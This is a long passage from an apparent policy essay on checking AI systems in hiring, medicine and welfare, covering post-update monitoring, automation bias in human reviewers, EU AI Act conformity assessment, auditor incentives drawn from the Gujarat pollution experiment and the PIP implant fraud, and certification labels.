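Before switching to a planned update, the hospital can save time by testing it on old cases with known outcomes. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes regular re-testing after updates as a pragmatic alternative to clinical trials. But old cases would not have revealed the Scottish problem, because the old images came from machines without the upgrade.

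Finally, a named person needs the authority to suspend the system, and the organisation needs another way to do the work. A hospital that no longer has enough radiologists to read scans without AI cannot easily switch it off. Setting the limit early also helps because people grow attached to a system that has run for years. Emma McGuigan of BCS, the British professional body for computing, told Cooper that people find such systems more credible as they age, while the biases remain.

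### The applicant nobody hired

Some outcomes are never logged. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of software that scores recorded job interviews, and lists the later job performance of the people hired as one outcome. Their performance can show that the software chose bad workers, but not that it rejected good ones. If the provider then retrains the software only on people who were hired, the mistaken rejections may never be discovered.

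The most direct remedy is to let some rejected people through at random. Suppose software picks 100 of 1,000 applicants for interview, and the employer also interviews 90 of the other 900, chosen at random. The interviewers aren't told who came from which list. They rate 60 of the 100 as suitable, but only 18 of the 90. The software does much better than chance, though it has probably turned away about 180 suitable people. With only 100 interviews, the employer would have had to reject many of them anyway. But if 15 of the 18 were women, and women made up half of the 90, the software would be rejecting suitable women far more often than suitable men.

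An interview is still only a judgement, and the employer would have to hire some of these people to see how they worked. Random selection is also harder to defend outside hiring. A welfare office that investigated people at random would burden many honest claimants, and no clinic would biopsy healthy women at random.

A cheaper version randomises only cases near the cut-off, where the software's decision is least certain. That would miss an applicant who scored very low because of a career gap. Employers could also compare strict and lenient recruiters by checking how well the people accepted only by the lenient ones later performed. Researchers could check whether rejected applicants found similar jobs elsewhere. Each of these methods misses some rejected applicants, and an employer that has used none of them knows very little about how many good applicants its software rejects.

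### Pre-approved changes and incident reports

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new clearance from the FDA for a significant change, which is awkward for software that the maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. The maker also explains how it will collect data and test the new version, what results that version must reach, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again.

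This avoids a long wait for each improvement while still holding the maker to a standard it set in advance. But the plan covers only changes the maker foresees and makes itself. A hospital upgrading its X-ray machines would not trigger it.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. Deployers must also monitor the systems, and suspend use if they have reason to think one presents a risk. Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if the system may have caused a death. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring could count. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk AI, will not apply in practice until December 2027 at the earliest.

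American companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Since a revision in 2025, they have had five days to report the most serious crashes and can report lesser ones monthly.

| | What the authority receives | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| US plans for changing medical devices | The plan, before the maker carries it out | That a device has a plan, often with a summary, but generally not the test results for each update |
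| EU duties on high-risk AI | Reports of serious incidents | No individual reports as a matter of course |
| US reporting of driverless car crashes | A report on each crash | A list of crashes with the company, place and severity, though companies can withhold some details as confidential |

The crash list is the most open of the three, although it leaves out mileage. The FDA also publishes reports of deaths and injuries that medical devices may have caused.

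Incident reporting works best when incidents are obvious, such as crashes. A recruiter may not notice that software is rejecting one group of applicants, so the European duty to report discrimination will depend on providers and deployers checking for such patterns, even though they might prefer not to find any.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

Putting a person between the software and the decision seems an obvious protection. Whether it is one depends on how many of the software's mistakes she catches and how many of its correct answers she spoils. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the mistakes but wrongly overrides 5% of the correct answers removes 30 errors and adds 45, so there are now 115. In general, she helps only if

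share of errors caught × software's error rate > share of correct answers overridden × (1 − software's error rate)

This gets harder as the software improves. If the software made only 10 mistakes in 1,000, the same reviewer would raise the total to about 57.

An employer that counts only how often its recruiters disagree with the software cannot tell whether their review improves hiring decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who made more exceptions had worse hires on average. The paper proposes comparing people working alone, people who see the AI's prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to evidence. The employer should measure the quality of the decisions and whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups of applicants than for others.

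### Laux's case for distrust

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) gives two reasons why human oversight fails. First, overseers may lack competence. For example, they may not understand the software, or may trust it too much or too little. Organisations also tend to adopt AI when it outperforms their staff, who must then correct its mistakes. Second, overseers may have the wrong incentives. A caseworker may be bored or short of time, and an outside auditor may want the client's business next year.

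Democracies deal with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, through courts, fixed terms and divided powers. Laux wants the same for AI oversight, mainly in public bodies, and proposes six principles:

- Organisations should justify their oversight with evidence that it works.
- Outside auditors should rotate.
- Groups should take some decisions instead of individuals.
- No single oversight body should hold too much power.
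- People whom a decision affects should be able to challenge it and hold overseers to account.
- Organisations should publish how their oversight works and how well overseers did in tests.

These principles can conflict, as Laux accepts. Rotation makes it harder for a company to capture its auditor but leaves the auditor with less experience, and groups can amplify their members' errors. Testing is easier for safety than for fairness, because people agree that an injury is bad but disagree about which disparities are. Even so, his demand for evidence is reasonable. Laux was writing about a draft of the AI Act. The final version requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but does not expressly require anyone to test whether overseers catch mistakes.

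### What reviewers catch

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They gave 528 American participants up to four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Participants first chose without AI, then with AI recommendations that the researchers had made neutral or biased.

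Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI recommended only the white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time. They favoured non-white candidates about as often when it recommended only them. When the bias was milder and modelled on real systems, the researchers found no significant difference between participants' choices and the AI's. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them.

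Most participants had little or no experience of hiring. The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not mean choosing a worse worker. The bias would show only as a pattern over many decisions, and each participant saw just one set of severely biased recommendations. Real recruiters see more cases, but they too would need totals for each group to notice the bias.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human oversight can help. On a gender fairness measure where higher is better, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and recruiters' choices from among them scored 0.791. Recruiters scored higher still when they searched for more candidates after seeing the AI's list. One possible reason these results differ from Wilson and colleagues' is that the recruiters could look beyond the list, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had only five people to choose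 from.

Wrong advice also misleads doctors who know it might be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected ones was about 28 points. Part of that loss comes from not having good advice, because the comparison group had correct AI help rather than none.

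Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In a smaller study of ten British screening readers, the AI failed to mark some cancers. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Both studies included far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see, so they show that AI can mislead reviewers but don't measure how often this happens in practice.

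### What improved detection

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

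We can't tell from the trial which part of the remedy worked. The light seems more useful, since a doctor can see from it which case needs her attention. But it depends on the other models detecting the mistake, and they may detect errors that researchers planted more reliably than errors that language models tend to share.

Explanations help only in some forms. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared several formats in radiology. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that doctors did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes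 increase their trust in wrong answers. An explanation is most useful if it points to something the reviewer can look up, such as a line in the CV or a spot on the scan.

Reviewers may also do better if they make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which advice influenced people much more when they saw it before deciding than after. However, deciding first takes longer, and organisations often buy the software to save time.

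When Wilson and colleagues had participants take a test of unconscious racial associations first, choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%. None of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

### Whether skills decline

A reviewer who relies on AI for years may lose the skill she needs to check it. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The 1,443 examinations in the study were not randomly assigned, so a change in the patients might explain part of the fall.

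A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The figures show how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
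| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

When the results were adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but they did not clearly learn from it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a moderate decline is possible. The trial also counted only larger polyps, and doctors might first lose the ability to spot small ones. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and practice gained over the two years could have hidden a loss of skill. A hospital could keep checking for such a loss by having its doctors do some examinations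 without AI each year and comparing the results.

### Giving people the human they ask for

Most people want a person involved, as the Quinnipiac poll on reading scans showed. But claiming that a human has checked the output can increase reliance on it. Zysk and colleagues asked 181 people to rate job applicants, then showed them a recommendation supposedly from AI and let them revise their ratings. On average, people moved their ratings 6% of the way towards the recommendation, but 33% if they had read, falsely, that an experienced colleague had verified it. The results varied widely between participants, but they suggest a danger in having two reviewers, because each may check less carefully when relying on the other.

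It is still reasonable to want a human involved. A recruiter can be held responsible, and can listen when an applicant explains a career gap. The Swedish mammography trial also showed that radiologists and AI can work well together. But in a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4's help and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. At least on such cases, keeping the doctors in charge lost much of what the model could have added.

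Someone who asks for a human reviewer probably expects a person who will read the file and be willing to disagree with the AI. An employer could show that its reviewers do this by planting known mistakes among the AI recommendations they check, using cases where no real applicant would be harmed. It could then publish how many of the mistakes they caught and how many good recommendations they overturned.

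## Who does the checking: self-assessment, independent auditors and regulators

An employer that plants mistakes to test its recruiters and publishes how many they caught is still reporting on itself, so job applicants have to trust that the mistakes were realistic and the count was honest. An outside auditor or a regulator could check this, although outsiders have weaknesses too. In polls, most people say they want someone independent to do the checking.

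| | Expertise | Access | Motive | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider assesses itself | Knows the system best, but may not know how customers use it | Everything it has built and recorded | Wants sales, but also fears lawsuits and recalls | Complete, if its managers agree |
| Independent auditor | Varies, though a good one has seen many similar systems | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Needs a reputation for accuracy, but also wants the client back next year | Usually none, beyond refusing to sign |
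| Regulator | Often short of technical staff | Can demand documents and data, if the law says so | Serves the public, but under political pressure and a tight budget | Can fine a company or order a system off the market, if the law says so |

None of the three is strong in every respect. New York's enforcement agency, for example, could fine employers but admitted that it lacked expertise in AI. Governments therefore often combine them: the provider tests its product, an auditor checks the tests and a regulator supervises the auditor. European law requires an independent auditor for only a few kinds of AI.

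### What European law requires before use

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act list what a high-risk system must satisfy before its provider sells it or puts it into use. For software that ranks job applicants, the main duties would be these:

- Risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests the software against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand.
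- Data quality: the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the software will rank, and the provider must look for biases in them.
- Documentation: the provider records how it built and tested the software, in enough detail for an authority to judge whether it complies, and the software keeps logs.
- Instructions: employers must learn how accurate the software is, and where it is known to fail.
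- Human oversight: the design must let a person understand the output, override it and stop the software.
- Accuracy, robustness and security: each must reach a level appropriate to the use.

The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for such things as approving a release or handling a complaint.

The Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy or fairness, so it does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or whether an impact ratio of 0.75 is acceptable. The provider chooses the measures and thresholds and must be able to defend them as appropriate. The choice of assessor matters because error rates generally cannot all be equal across groups, so two competent assessors could choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

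### Which systems need an outside body

The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces the Act's rules on who checks that a system meets these requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The outside assessors are "notified bodies", testing and certification organisations that a government has authorised to assess products under EU law. This year's amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the rules for products.

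| System | Who assesses it before use |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, public benefits, credit, critical infrastructure, and the other listed areas apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards, in which case it may assess itself |
| Medical devices, lifts and similar products | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI requirements added to the assessment |
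| Machinery | Whoever machinery law requires, once the Commission has written equivalent AI requirements into it |

In seven of the eight listed areas, nobody outside the provider has to check a system before it goes on sale. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own documentation, checks that its design process matches that documentation, and signs a declaration. A welfare agency that built its own eligibility software would be the provider, deployer and assessor.

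The Act's preamble explains that lawmakers did not require outside assessment everywhere from the start because certifiers had too little experience with such systems. That was a reasonable concern. The Commission may extend the requirement to the other seven areas later if self-assessment works badly and enough notified bodies are available. But certifiers will not gain much experience with hiring tools if no provider is required to use a certifier.

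Including AI in a product does not by itself mean that a notified body must assess it. If the law on a product lets manufacturers assess their own products after applying official standards, they can still do so, but only if they have also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

After a system is released, national authorities can demand the provider's documentation and data, and in some cases its source code, and can order the provider to fix or withdraw the system. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can get documents through these authorities. When the same company or group has made both a system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the Commission's AI Office usually takes over. It can enter the company's premises, question staff and order access to the system. A company that refuses faces penalties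 of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. These powers are strong, but an authority is unlikely to use them unless it suspects a problem, and unfair rejections are rarely noticed.

### Dates and unfinished standards

Lawmakers postponed the requirements because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The requirements now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for products.

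Older systems get more time. A hiring tool already on the market on 2 December 2027 does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling the same design to new customers. This gives the provider a reason to describe each update as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The missing standards will supply most of the detail that the Act leaves out. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested, reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that complies with such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity". An authority that doubts the system then has to prove that it breaks the rules. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight,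 accuracy and cybersecurity.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. One was to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules, says EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* forecasts publication in January 2027.

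EN 18286 covers quality management systems. A company could follow every procedure in it and still produce a poor hiring tool, so compliance is weak evidence that a tool is fair or competent.

Completing the set of standards will also reduce outside checking of face recognition. Until the set is complete, a provider needs a notified body to assess its system. After that, a provider that applies all the standards may assess itself.

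### Colorado and Illinois

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care and carry out yearly impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops both requirements but keeps disclosure, documentation and record-keeping duties. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

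Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Even then, the state may not enforce it at first. LawFuel reported in June that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will file only when the state has finished its detailed rules. Under the replacement, a rejected applicant may learn more about the software used to reject her, but the new law drops the yearly assessment that might have found bias in it.

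In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring large developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### When a company picks and pays its auditor

The reliability of an independent audit depends on the auditor's incentives to be honest. Usually the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. If companies replace strict auditors with lenient ones, the strict auditors will either relax their standards or go out of business, even if nobody takes a bribe.

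The results can mislead even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a tool really selects 50% of men and 37.5% of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. An auditor who examines 100 men and 100 women will, by chance, find a ratio of 0.8 or more about 35% of the time. If the company hires five auditors and each draws a fresh sample, the chance that at least one reports 0.8 or more is

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88

A company that commissions several audits can publish the favourable report and withhold the rest, and readers would see nothing wrong with the published one. Requiring companies to register every audit before it starts would prevent this, because readers could then see that reports were missing.

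### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the incentive comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed the auditors' position:

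- The auditor was assigned at random, so the factory could not shop around.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Engineers from elsewhere returned to a random sample of factories and took the measurements again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, an implausible number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the figure was 59% in the repeat measurements. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

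The factories with reformed audits also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Gujarat later adopted random assignment more widely.

### How far it carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same for AI, and one of the remedies, having a second auditor repeat the check, may work even better. A second auditor who runs the same calculation on the same hiring records should get exactly the same impact ratio. Chimney emissions vary from hour to hour, so an auditor can blame a discrepancy on the weather or the day's production.

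Re-checks need not be frequent if the penalty for a false report is large. Suppose an auditor gains extra business worth g by writing a falsely flattering report. A re-check happens with probability q and always exposes the false report, which costs the auditor L. Lying is then profitable only if g is greater than q × L. If the business is worth £20,000 and one audit in ten is re-checked, the auditor must lose more than £200,000 when caught for lying to be unprofitable. For most firms, that would mean losing their licence to audit, which is possible only if auditors are required to have one.

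Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors took standard measurements, so one could replace another, but few AI auditors understand both sepsis alarms and hospital records. If only three are qualified, a random draw is still fairly predictable. A regulator could still choose at random among those qualified for a given kind of system, and charge providers a fee to finance a central fund.

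The larger difference is that Gujarat had a numerical limit and a regulator with the power to close factories, so truthfully reporting a reading over the limit could lead to a closure. New York's hiring law has no such limit. The experiment is good evidence that appointing auditors independently and re-checking their work would make AI audits more accurate, but much weaker evidence that these measures would make AI fairer, unless someone has the power to act on the figures.

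### A certificate for the wrong silicone

A strict auditor can also miss a fraud by looking in the wrong place. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality management system since 1997. It announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

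TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that its task was to examine the company's procedures, not the implants. A German patient argued in court that checking invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the wrong silicone. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the products or inspect business records, although it had to act on signs that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires surprise inspections of the makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

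Assigning auditors at random would probably not have helped here, since any auditor who followed the same routine would have seen the same tidy files. The parallel with AI is close, because the first harmonised standard under the AI Act also concerns quality management. An auditor could certify that a company has a sound procedure for testing bias without running a test itself.

### What an auditor needs to see

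The claims an auditor can support depend on what the company lets her examine.

| Access | Claims about bias | Claims about competence | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the system queries | Whether changing only a name changes the result | How well it handles cases the auditor has written | How it treats the people who really apply |
| Records of real use, with outcomes | Selection and error rates for each group | How many cases it catches, and how many of its flags are correct, at that site | Why the rates differ |
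| Training data and documentation | Whether past prejudice could have shaped the labels | Whether test questions leaked into training | Whether the system learned the fault |
| Internals, such as code and parameters | Which details lower a score, in simpler systems | Whether the version tested is the version on sale | What staff do with the output |
| Company records and interviews | Whether the company buried an unfavourable audit | Whether reviewers really check the output | Whatever staff conceal |

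Querying a system would not have revealed that Amsterdam's training labels came from subjective suspicions, or that Epic's sepsis model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. But even with full access to the billions of numbers that make up a large language model, an auditor may not be able to say why it ranked one applicant above another. Records of real use would be more helpful for most questions about unequal results.

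Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because this allows useful tests while exposing few trade secrets and little personal data. To decide how much more access an auditor needs, they compare an audit to a hypothesis test and a trial. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the tool complies with the law, and asks whether the evidence available to her could overturn it. If it could not, even if the presumption were false, she needs more access.

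The result can depend on which side has the burden of proof. In the earlier example, an employer interviewed 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the 95% interval for the impact ratio ran from 0.59 to 1.09. With these data, an auditor could not disprove a legal presumption that the tool is fair, and the provider could not disprove a presumption that the ratio is below 0.8. The EU's presumption of conformity puts the burden on the authorities, so they need good access more than anyone else.

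Annex VII of the AI Act entitles notified bodies to the training and test data, lets them run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and gives them access to the trained model as a last resort. But most high-risk systems never go to a notified body, and an auditor whom a company hires voluntarily gets only the access the contract allows.

European privacy rules may also hinder independent audits. The amended Act lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias when they cannot do so any other way, provided no "other parties" can access the data. Read literally, that condition would keep an independent bias auditor from seeing the records she most needs. She could write the tests and have the company run them, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. She would have more reason to trust the totals if she watched the code run on the company's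 premises.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors state how much confidence their audits justify. The proposal is for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and it covers safety and security more than fairness in hiring. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a single system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, which includes reviewing its training processes and governance records and interviewing staff. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level.

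Brundage and colleagues think current practice reaches the first level at best, and that the top two are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that test or certify AI and could gain from more auditing, but their account of what their field can do is unflattering. The labels would also be useful for hiring tools, because an applicant who read that an audit was at the lowest level would know that the auditor had largely taken the vendor's word.

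### Who is qualified to audit

Anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. In older fields, an accreditation body assesses laboratories and certifiers, and those that fail lose their recognition. The EU has begun to build such a system for AI. Its 2026 amendments sort AI into types, such as image-processing systems, text-processing systems, and agents, and a notified body must apply for each type it wants to assess. This should prevent a body that specialises in medical images from certifying a chatbot. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them for now, if officials have checked their independence and expertise, but they must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028.

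The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, considered certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting firms. It favoured certifying professionals, because there are few settled standards for judging methods or firms. The government planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assurers need, as a basis for later certification. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance techniques. This is a sensible order, but for now British companies can still hire auditors who have not signed a code of ethics or passed an exam.

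Brundage and colleagues want accreditation too, along with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect accounting firms. Such a board could carry out the re-checks that worked in Gujarat.

Accreditation requires a method that a trained person can follow. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of one. The assurer first identifies who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, from deciding what problem it should solve to monitoring it in use. She interviews those people and collects the data, code and documents. Then she grades each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome. Finally, she gives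 the system one of four overall grades, the lowest of which means that she did not get enough access to judge.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first was a document-labelling tool that a large private firm had already stopped using, and they interviewed four employees. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people. They also showed the method to six experts, recruited partly through their own contacts, in a ten-minute presentation followed by questions. The researchers report early signs that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system.

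The researchers rightly call this evidence exploratory, because the people who designed the method also applied it, and they interviewed nobody who was seeking housing. They also count an assessor as a third party if she is outside the team that built and runs the system, so a colleague from another department might qualify. An obvious next step is to have two outside teams grade the same system without conferring. If one graded it basic and the other industry-leading, the grade would depend more on the assessor than on the system.

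Even so, this is more testing than most such methods get. An earlier review that the paper cites found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

### Cost, secrecy and audits as cover

Small companies object that audits cost too much. A £50,000 audit adds 5p per applicant for a vendor that screens a million people a year, but £10 for one that screens 5,000. The EU lets smaller firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which is a reasonable concession on paperwork. Extending it to the tests themselves would be a mistake, because a small vendor's software can reject people just as unfairly. Public money could pay for some audits, or several employers could share the cost of auditing a tool they all use, provided the auditor also reports results at each employer's own cut-off.

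Companies also say that giving auditors deep access would expose trade secrets and personal data. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts. An AI company could likewise let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files on its premises. This would answer the companies' objection, but it does less for the applicant, who would see only an edited summary.

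The most serious objection is that an audit can make bad practice look acceptable. TÜV Rheinland's certificate helped PIP sell its implants, and one published audit in New York was based on random scores. A company with a certificate may also find it easier to dismiss complaints. The best protection is for auditors to claim less. They can name the version and site a report covers, list what they were not allowed to see, and have the report lapse when the system changes. They also need to be free to publish that they could not reach a verdict, as Kim and colleagues' lowest grade allows. Clients will seldom welcome that grade, which is another reason for someone else to pay for the audit.

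Some critics would say that auditing also shields a system from more basic objections, because it treats the system's use as legitimate. An assurer who arrives after a system is finished can do little for people who object to the project itself, as the welfare recipients in Amsterdam did. Kim and colleagues want assurers to come in at the start and ask whether using AI would be better than the existing process. An assurer could then report that the people affected had said no, but whoever commissioned the system would still decide whether to go ahead.

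## What the public is told: certificates, registers and rights of appeal

Few job applicants will read an auditor's claims, however carefully she limits them. Most people need something shorter, such as a logo, an entry in a public list or a letter giving the reasons for a decision. Each of these leaves out most of what the auditor found, and people may trust it even if the audit was poor. Someone harmed by a decision may get more from a right to appeal or claim compensation than from any of these.

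### From an audit report to a logo

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool against a standard that requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8. She finds a ratio of 0.81 for Black women, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.97.

| Form | What it contains | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The ratio and interval, the version and cut-off tested, and the 12% of applicants whose race was unknown | Nothing, if she can follow it |
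| Public summary | The ratio of 0.81 | That the true ratio could easily be below 0.8 |
| Certificate | "Meets the standard", with a version and a date | That the tool only just passed |
| Logo | A symbol | What the standard covers, and which version met it |

Some loss of detail is unavoidable, but the certifier can make the detail recoverable. If the logo carries a number that leads to the certificate, and the certificate links to the summary and report, then a suspicious applicant, her lawyer or a journalist can trace the claim back to the evidence.

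### What a label does to trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues tested reactions to a real Swiss label for digital services. To earn it, a company must meet 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", which includes treating all users equally. The researchers interviewed 12 people, then surveyed 302 Swiss residents. Respondents each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, read about the label, then rated both again as if the AI had earned it.

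| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The paper's effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51 compare the average change with how much people's changes varied. Compared with the spread of the original ratings, high-stakes trust rose by only about 0.3 standard deviations. The label made the most difference for hiring, where typical willingness to use the AI rose from 36 to 64, though only 66 people chose that use.

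Every respondent saw the label and gave both sets of ratings within a 15-minute survey, so some may have raised their scores because they could guess what the researchers expected. Only 55% said the label addressed their concerns about AI. Interviewees wanted a figure for accuracy, which the label lacked, and some feared that leaving it out would encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees thought "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected, compared with 11 for security.

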